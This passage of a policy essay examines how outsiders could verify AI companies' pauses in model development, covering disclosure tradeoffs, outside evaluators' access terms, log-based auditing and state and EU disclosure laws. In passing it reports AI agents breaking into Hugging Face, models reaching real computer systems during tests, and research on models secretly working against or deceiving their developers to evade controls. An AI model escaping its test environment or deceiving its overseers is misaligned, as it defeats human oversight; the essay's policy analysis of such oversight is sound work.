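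The most dangerous item to publish is an unrepaired security weakness, because it could lead an attacker to the weights. Companies can describe their security work without giving attackers such help. Anthropic said that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure shows the scale of the work without revealing where the problems were, but readers cannot tell from it how many remain.

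Even a notice with no technical detail can point towards a weakness. If a company suddenly stops all use of tools by its best models, attackers can guess that it has found a gap in its defences and look for it. A badly worded resumption condition can narrow their search. If the company says it will resume after replacing a particular isolation program, it tells attackers which software is weak. If it instead says it will resume once an outside team has tried and failed to escape from its test environment, others can check the condition and attackers learn much less.

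A company's silence can be informative too. Readers benefit from knowing that no incident caused the November delay. But if Anthropic says this every time there was no incident, readers will suspect one the next time it gives no reason. A company could avoid this by promising in advance to publish the cause of every pause after a fixed interval.

### Publishing later or less precisely

Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish the details once a repair is available. A company that pauses development could similarly announce the start date and the paused activity at once, then describe the weakness after repairing it. OpenAI followed this order with the flaws behind its September pause, but it also withheld the restart date.

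Delayed publication is a poor choice for the dates of a pause. Anthropic's risk reports cover events only up to about a month before publication, so its August 2026 report stopped at 15 July. thezvi thought this gap would have been fine a year earlier but now seemed long. With a month's delay, the public would have learned of OpenAI's 11-day pause in September only after it was over. A company that withholds a detail for good reason should give a date for publishing it, because otherwise nobody will notice if the company never does.

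Reporting computing power in ranges works better than delaying the figures. Suppose RL training takes 30% of a company's computing power before a pause and 4% during it. The company could report "25 to 50%" for the earlier period and "below 10%" for the later one. Readers would see a large fall, while rivals would not learn whether the original share was 30% or 45%. If the company reported "below 50%" both times, readers would learn nothing about the pause. The ranges have to be narrow enough to show the change the company claims.

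Another option is to publish a conclusion about a whole category without the individual facts. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about their most capable internal models and about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that included non-public facts only with the companies' approval. The exercise shows that competitors can agree to disclose some information about unreleased models, though each kept control over its own facts.

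The European Union requires a compromise of this kind for training data. Its AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of the content they used for training, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The developer states which types of data it used, such as text, images or video, and gives the quantity of each as a range. The ranges are very wide. For text, the middle one runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. The developer also names the large public datasets it used and lists the top 10% of web domains its own crawlers drew on, measured by volume of content. Small companies can list fewer. The developer describes licensed and private data in more general terms and does not have to list individual works.

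The owner of a large website can learn from such a summary that a developer probably used the site. A competitor cannot rebuild the dataset from it, because the summary omits how the developer filtered the material and in what proportions it mixed the sources. The list of domains still reveals something about the developer's choices, and the European Union accepted that disclosure mainly so that copyright holders and others could exercise their rights.

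The summary itself would do little to help anyone check a pause. Developers must publish it when they put a model on the European market, and a training run that has not started has produced no model. A pause notice also seldom needs to mention data sources, unless the company is pausing training on a particular kind of data. The template is the useful part, because readers can see which answers are missing when every company fills in the same form. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their 2026 announcements in their own formats, so a reader could easily miss that most of them had no start date or baseline.

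### How well companies have kept voluntary promises

Even a well-designed short statement leaves readers relying on the company's word, so it matters whether AI companies have kept their earlier promises. The best-known test of this covers eight commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. They searched for evidence in what 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024.

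The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The companies scored especially low on their commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 at zero. These figures are now fairly old, and a zero means only that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence. A company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would have scored the same as one that did nothing.

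Companies scored lowest on the promise they have most reason to keep quiet about, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that security concerns may explain the silence. They still thought that companies could probably disclose more without harming their security or finances. A company can confirm that it restricts which employees can access the weights, for instance, without describing the controls. Wang and colleagues also criticized the design of the commitments, because nobody had set up a way to monitor them or tell the public about progress. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and suggested that companies report after six months on what they had done. Both proposals would suit a limited pause, though a pause of a few weeks would need a much earlier report.

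Outsiders can easily check a promise to publish a document, because they can see whether the document exists. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so. Keeping the promise would not have required them to reveal technical secrets.

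Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure the companies' promises rather than their conduct, but the study helps to explain why conduct is so hard to measure. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who would take the final decision. If a company promises only that it "may consider" a pause, an outsider cannot show that it broke the promise. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the companies could improve without waiting for new methods.

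A company can also change a promise before it falls due. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic's policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests originally promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised its standards in October 2024. It later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. The main version history page did not mention that Anthropic had dropped the original promise, though a marked-up comparison linked from that page did. Whether or not this was a breach, a reader would have had to compare the documents closely to notice the change.

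A more general criticism is that AI companies define what safety means, evaluate whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) made this argument and rated voluntary commitments "failing" on four of six dimensions of governance and "strained" on the other two. The ratings concern the design of the commitments, not how many were broken. The same criticism of self-assessment applies to the pauses of 2026.

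None of these studies shows that AI companies commonly lie about their safety work, but an accurate statement can still mislead by leaving things out. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". That report was far longer than any pause announcement, and Anthropic publishes more about its risks than most of its competitors. Readers of a short statement about a pause would find it even harder to tell what the company had left out.

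## The case for outside evaluators, and how much of their evidence to publish

Anthropic showed METR confidential material, which let METR judge what the company's public risk report left out. Supporters of outside evaluation want to check pauses in the same way. A company would let a few outsiders examine its confidential records, under an agreement that protects its secrets, and the outsiders would publish their conclusions. Readers would then not have to rely on the company's own account of records they cannot see.

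If outside evaluators report that a pause held, readers need to know whether the evaluators saw enough to notice a breach and were free to report one. For years, evaluators usually did not meet both conditions. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, as informal pilots or research collaborations. It did not consider this work meaningful oversight and asked people not to describe it as auditing. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators often still had limited access to models, limited information and little time. They noted that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

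### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

The terms for evaluators improved quickly in the autumn of 2026. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more open with some evaluators.

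A week later Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. It was also developing three tiers of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | What a narrow investigation needs | More information than in tier 1 | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
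| **Right to publish** | Only with Anthropic's approval | Without approval | Without approval |
| **Redactions** | Anthropic approves the whole text | Anthropic can require them; evaluators can dispute them in public | Anthropic can require them; evaluators can dispute them in public |
| **Evaluator reported so far** | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | None | METR |

The METR team has company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. It withholds model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share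 them when the stakes justify it.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

These rights matter a great deal for checking a pause. If a tier 1 evaluator found that a forbidden training run had gone ahead, Anthropic could refuse to let it publish the finding. A favourable report from the same evaluator would therefore be weak evidence, since an unfavourable one might never have appeared. An evaluator with METR's rights could report the breach, though perhaps without the supporting figures on training and computing power, which Anthropic treats as commercial secrets.

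OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI will share source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, which was to match Anthropic's offer of access close to an employee's.

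Apollo published the most detailed terms. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts weaken its conclusions. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and, for many of the assessors, approves each team member. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones has a stake here, because its parent organization has sued OpenAI.

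Under its terms, Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which could hamper a check on a pause. If an engineer told Apollo that a supposedly delayed run was never due to start that month, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report the refusal but would have to find the original schedule before publishing what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or malicious claims, but it also means that an evaluator needs documents as well as interviews.

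OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. They do not check a pause, and neither did the most thorough outside examination of an AI developer published by the end of November.

### What METR could see and publish at Anthropic

METR's report measured how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, based on a study its staff carried out from 12 August to 29 October. Some of Anthropic's high-risk RL environments were still paused while METR was there, but METR did not set out to verify a pause. It also worked under older terms than those Anthropic announced in October. According to McCandlish's post, which ETV Bharat reproduced, the work began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it. Still, METR used many of the same kinds of records that an evaluator would use to check a pause.

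According to thezvi, who quoted METR's report at length, Anthropic provided:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- measures of progress in pretraining and RL training
- figures on training compute in many areas
- headcounts, and estimates of which staff had contributed to which advances
- counts of code changes, and spending over time on running AI agents
- internal surveys and documents
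- about 15 interviews with key staff, on a broad set of topics agreed beforehand that left out the most sensitive ones

Two Anthropic researchers met METR often and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data. METR believed the two researchers knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Their work helped METR greatly, but it also meant that METR depended on Anthropic's staff to find and explain much of the evidence. According to The Indian Express, METR described its "pipeline of information" as relatively narrow and reported that Anthropic had denied a small number of its requests.

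METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a lower figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

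METR was less certain about the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, but considered that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The index could also exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. The METR team had internal disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though most of those who worked on the project accepted the estimate.

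METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information in it, which allowed the company to remove most of METR's best evidence. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and it used that right fully. uncutnews.ch shows that METR included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

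METR acknowledged that much of the missing evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. This mattered because one METR employee read the findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed a risk threshold in its own policy.

Anthropic's October terms might not have produced a much fuller report, because the report was largely about what made training methods better, and even narrow categories of redaction would matter if one of them covered those methods. METR's earlier report on four companies, covering February and March 2026, lost much less to redaction. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything else important to its conclusions. In that report, METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies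 might act against their developers' wishes, which an evaluator can assess with fewer details of how to build a better model.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence itself

Ajeya Cotra was the METR employee who thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Six weeks before the report appeared, she had argued in a personal capacity that outside evaluators should aim to publish the evidence behind their conclusions (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra 2026). She was responding to a growing discussion of how evaluators could verify companies' promises to slow down. She thought verification was a valuable role for evaluators, but worried that people were talking about auditing before there was enough to audit.

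Cotra argued that AI companies' claims about safety are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove cleanly. She added that no company publishes a set of claims that covers all the important questions about losing control of AI. An evaluator who compared a company's claims with the facts could therefore confirm all of them and still miss the main danger.

Her other premise was that the science is young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether a model behaves well in general or has only learned to do well on them. Nobody can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce far more dangerous systems. Two competent evaluators could study the same company and disagree about whether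 it was safe.

Cotra concluded that the field mostly needs more evidence. Evaluators should work like scientists: propose explanations, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the data as possible. The public would still have to trust them not to lie, but other scientists could read the data and disagree with their judgement. She expected three benefits:

1. Companies could learn from each other. Competitors find it difficult, legally and socially, to share details in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. These documents seldom contain enough detail for another company to reproduce a method and find out whether it works.
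2. Scientists outside the companies could help to set safety standards. They stand to be harmed by a catastrophe but have much less to gain from faster development than company employees do, so they would probably accept more delay in exchange for safety.
3. Readers could judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a careless or overly friendly one can look as good as a rigorous one.

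She conceded that evaluators will never be able to publish everything. She shared responsibility for METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, and that report described its methods but omitted its prompts and code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret the published evidence about as well as she could.

The main reply to Cotra is McCandlish's warning that such details could help others go faster, which applies most to her first benefit. She wants companies to publish enough for competitors to reproduce their safety methods, but competitors can use the same details to reproduce methods that make models more capable. Sometimes these are the same methods, as when RL training teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably, which makes it safer and more useful.

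The reply is less persuasive against her other two benefits. Scientists would need less detail to judge whether METR's estimate was reasonable than a competitor would need to copy Anthropic's research. Anthropic would have to show why no summary or range could give scientists enough detail. It may be able to show this for some passages, but it removed so much that outsiders cannot tell how hard it looked for alternatives.

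For a limited pause, the disagreement is smaller than it appears. Cotra's premise that company claims are too vague to verify is true of most pauses announced in 2026, but a company could easily be precise about dates and activities. For example, an evaluator can test the claim "We started no pretraining run between 15 November and 5 January" without any new science. If the records are complete, two competent evaluators should reach the same answer, so the public loses little by seeing only their conclusion and an account of how they reached it.

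For a decision to resume training, the test results and the standard the company had to meet should be public wherever possible, even if the records of the stoppage remain confidential. Cotra expects experts to disagree on questions like whether a model's alignment is good enough to justify a larger training run. Readers given only a statement that the company met its standard would have to accept someone's judgement on an unsettled scientific matter.

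### What an evaluator would need to confirm a pause

An evaluator has to work out when the paused work would otherwise have happened and whether any of it happened during the pause. No published evaluation has done this for an AI company, but the necessary records almost certainly exist, because a developer needs them to run its data centres.

To check Anthropic's November delay, an evaluator would start with the schedules written before the company decided to wait. A schedule written afterwards could contain a convenient date, so the evaluator would check the schedules' edit histories and compare them with chip reservations, messages between teams and plans for later stages. These records would also help the evaluator judge whether the data and chips were ready in November, and so how much of the delay was due to the new safety standard.

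The evaluator would use job logs to find out whether the paused work continued. The scheduling software that assigns chips to jobs in a large data centre records who started each job, when it ran and how many chips it used. The evaluator could use these records to pick out the jobs large enough to be forbidden. Job names would not be enough to show what those jobs did, since an engineer can label a training run as a test. For a sample of them, the evaluator would need to look at the code and settings that launched the job, or have an engineer demonstrate what it did.

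A dishonest company might leave a job out of the logs, so the evaluator would compare them with separate records of computing capacity. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. Over six weeks they could provide 100.8 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour). If the logs account for 90 million and records of idle time and repairs for another 7 million, 3.8 million are missing, equivalent to about 3,800 chips running for the whole six weeks. The cause might be innocent, such as a fault in the logging software, but the evaluator would have to find it before confirming the pause. For rented chips, the cloud provider's invoices give a total that the AI company did not produce itself. The evaluator would need a complete list of data centres to make this comparison.

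Private interviews can reveal gaps in the documents. An engineer may know that a team moved its training to a different cluster, or that nobody had ever taken the November date seriously. The evaluator should choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager present. The day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, CNA reported. It also asked them to allow timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. The Indian Express reported that the companies, in their negotiations with evaluators, had discussed having employees watch evaluators work. This might prevent leaks, but staff would be less likely to admit a breach in front of a colleague the company had sent to watch.

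None of these checks requires a copy of the weights or the training data. A log entry shows how many chips a job used and for how long, but does not contain the model it produced. A schedule names a dataset without including its contents. The settings of a training run are more sensitive because they can reveal the architecture. The company could hide those settings, or show them on its own computers and let the evaluator take away only notes. OpenAI has already agreed to share checkpoints and training data with assessors where an evaluation needs them, so it would have difficulty arguing that an evaluator cannot be trusted with job logs.

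Afterwards, the evaluator could publish its conclusion along with the period and data centres it covered, the number of jobs it inspected and people it interviewed, and any requests the company refused. This would provide much of what Cotra wants for judging evaluators without giving competitors a method to copy. Readers could also judge how far the result should reassure them if, for example, the evaluator could inspect only half of the company's computing capacity.

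The evaluator would also have to work quickly. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published its report a week after finishing, but OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days. Evaluators already inside the company could have checked that pause as it happened. Others could still reconstruct it later if the company had kept the logs.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who can trust them

Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include independence, which it defines as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets most of this definition. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, which it also needs for its own research and engineering. A company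 that disliked METR's findings could withdraw both.

METR has criticized a company that it relies on for access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Using non-public material from Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic later gave METR far more access, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. This is encouraging, but it concerns one evaluator and one company, and outsiders seldom hear about the evaluations that companies turn down.

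Companies can also influence a report without vetoing it. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the researchers' report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed. Even a change of emphasis could matter in a finding about a pause, for example if "we found no forbidden runs in the records we saw" became "the pause held". More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access and protection from retaliation by companies.

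Even a fully independent team may be too small. Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get teams of examiners with decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports his concern. Mother Jones reported that the researchers had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. But checking one pause is a much narrower task than auditing a company, and software can add up chip-hours reliably. Six people could probably check a pause if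 the company's logs were in good order and the list of forbidden work was clear.

Evaluators must also be able to keep secrets, because companies fear leaks to rivals. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a closed group inside METR may see. METR limits who knows what partly to reduce the damage a disloyal employee could do. Its team embedded at Anthropic is closed off even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. AI companies have considered also barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. That would make leaks less likely, but qualified evaluators are scarce, and under such a rule nobody could compare how different companies carried out their pauses.

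Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions, which lose their value if a developer can train its model on them. Someone checking a pause would similarly want to hide from the company which days, data centres or employees they planned to examine. This would be difficult for an evaluator who works on company hardware and makes every request through company staff. Direct access to the logs, without having to ask for each file, would help.

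An evaluator can do none of this unless the company invites it. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated different terms with each. Some experts told Reuters that, without legislation or agreed standards, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. The White House accord that both companies signed in September provides for independent reviews but, according to RBC-Ukraine, gives no clear instructions on how to carry them out.

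## The case for a legal duty to disclose

A law could take these choices away from the companies. The case for one is that a company left to choose will tend to disclose what flatters it. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in most detail about what they had fixed, and OpenAI reported the end of its September pause three weeks late. Such announcements can give readers too favourable a picture even if every sentence is true.

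Treating silence as bad news could push companies with nothing to hide to disclose more, but only if readers know there is something to disclose. Nobody outside an AI company knows whether it planned a training run for November, so nobody would notice if it didn't disclose the plan.

A legislature can punish false statements and require companies to give officials information that would be unsafe to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor released, based its principles on "trust but verify". California's legislature then found that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, and made some of this reporting compulsory.

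### What California and New York require

By August 2026, three states had enacted laws on developers' safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an American policy group. California's SB 53 came first, New York's RAISE Act copies much of it, and Illinois passed SB 315. The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

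Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

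The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same publication rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final amendment in March 2026. The laws differ more in how they treat incidents, penalties and staff.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
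| **Confidential filing** | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, normally every three months | Same |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or reasonably believes, that one has occurred |
| **Maximum civil penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
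| **Who can seek the penalty** | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| **Protection for staff who report breaches** | A separate chapter | No section on it |

Both laws let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These requirements are stricter than the practice in the voluntary announcements of 2026, where readers could not tell whether the company had left anything out.

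Neither law requires a company to disclose that it has begun, broken or ended a pause. The duties apply when a company releases a model, changes its framework, assesses the risks of internal use or has a critical incident. Holding off on a training run doesn't trigger them. The framework must cover how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally, but it doesn't have to cover decisions to start or resume training.

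A developer might have to report the incident that triggers a pause, but the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The other reportable incidents are those that involve catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any reported deaths or injuries, so the break-in would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way. Even then, OpenAI would have had to describe the incident, not the pause that followed. The public would not see the report either, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymized yearly summaries.

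The laws are more useful once a company has promised to pause, because breaking a commitment written into its legally required framework is a violation. The company can avoid this by making the promise somewhere else. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary safety policy". Amodei announced the November delay in an essay. Any law built around a company's own framework has this weakness unless it adds a duty that applies to training itself.

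Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company would probably break this rule if it announced that it had stopped pretraining to protect its weights but carried on. It would not break the rule if it said nothing about the pause or the breach.

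The fines are too small to deter much. New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but the amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A lawsuit by the state would still harm a company more than the fine, because it would damage the company's reputation and could bring internal records into court.

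### Protection for employees who report a breach

A prosecutor can punish a false statement only after learning that it is false, most likely from an employee. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give employees who use it monthly updates, and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

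An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can order the company to stop the retaliation during the case and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. The engineer most likely to notice a forbidden training run may work on data centres and have no such responsibility. California's general whistleblower law still covers other staff, but it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary pause is not necessarily illegal.

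The ban on false statements narrows this gap. If a company tells the public that its pause held and an engineer knows that it did not, the engineer can report a suspected violation of SB 53 as well as a broken promise. Requiring a company to confirm in writing that it kept to its pause therefore gives its employees better grounds for speaking up. New York's RAISE Act contains the same ban but no staff protections of its own, so employees there would have to rely on general labour law.

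### What the European Union asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, before putting a model on the market, a report on the model's risks. The signatory publishes summaries of these documents only where needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about such risks.

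The AI Act comes closer than either state law to requiring a company to reveal its training plans. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set computing threshold, which can be before training ends. But the developer does not have to publish the notice or file another if it then postpones the run, so the Commission could know about a planned model without being told of a pause.

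Developers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the Act's definition of such incidents was tailored to AI systems, and that relying on its wording alone could defeat the purpose of reporting. A broader reading might cover more of the incidents that lead to pauses. Neither the code nor the Act specifically requires developers to report that a pause began, was broken or ended.

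### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had disclosed a delay to its next model to investors five weeks before Amodei's essay. Its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, became public on 26 October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog critical of the company, the prospectus disclosed a recent decision to postpone pretraining a new base model by more than a month. The blog treats this as the delay that Amodei announced in November. The timing fits, but Anthropic did not name the run in either document in a way that would confirm the match.

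The disclosure appeared among the risks to the business. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the pause was meant to protect model weights and intellectual property from theft, and that Anthropic warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic also told investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals because of its safety measures. Amodei's essay gave better alignment as another reason and presented the delay as a sign of responsibility. The disclosure and the essay are compatible, but each emphasizes what its audience would want to know.

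Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses if the version in the prospectus contained a falsehood or misleading omission that would matter to a reasonable investor. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore had a reason to ask Anthropic for evidence of the delay. This makes the statement more credible than a blog post, though readers do not know what the banks asked for.

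The prospectus also makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay for the November essay, because the company used it to announce the decision before any run planned for November was due to start. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company that submits confidential drafts in the US must make them all public at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic submitted its first draft on 1 June. Readers could help date the decision by comparing the drafts to see when the delay first appeared, although the lawyers may have added it some time after the decision.

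The prospectus provides little of the information needed to check the pause. It does not give the original start date or a test for resuming, and the people who prepared it could not vouch for what Anthropic would do later. If Anthropic had quietly begun the run in December, the October statement that it had decided to wait could still have been true when investors read it.

Once a company lists its shares, it must publish regular financial reports, and investors can sue over false statements it makes knowingly or recklessly. But American law does not require it to announce every important event as soon as it happens. The company would have to disclose the start, breach or end of a pause only if a specific rule applied or if its earlier statements would otherwise mislead investors. A two-week pause could easily pass without a separate announcement.

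Securities law also protects investors rather than the public. If a company secretly broke a pause and pulled ahead of its rivals, its shares might rise, and shareholders would have no loss to claim unless the price fell when the breach became public. Unlisted companies do not face the same reporting rules, and Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to list its shares.

Even a truthful disclosure can be hard to find. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* noted that the risks filled nearly a third of a 335-page document. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Some of the details were still valuable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that models had reached real computer systems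 during test sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. It described the incidents as previously undisclosed, though they closely resemble those Anthropic had announced in July.

### Proposals for a national rule

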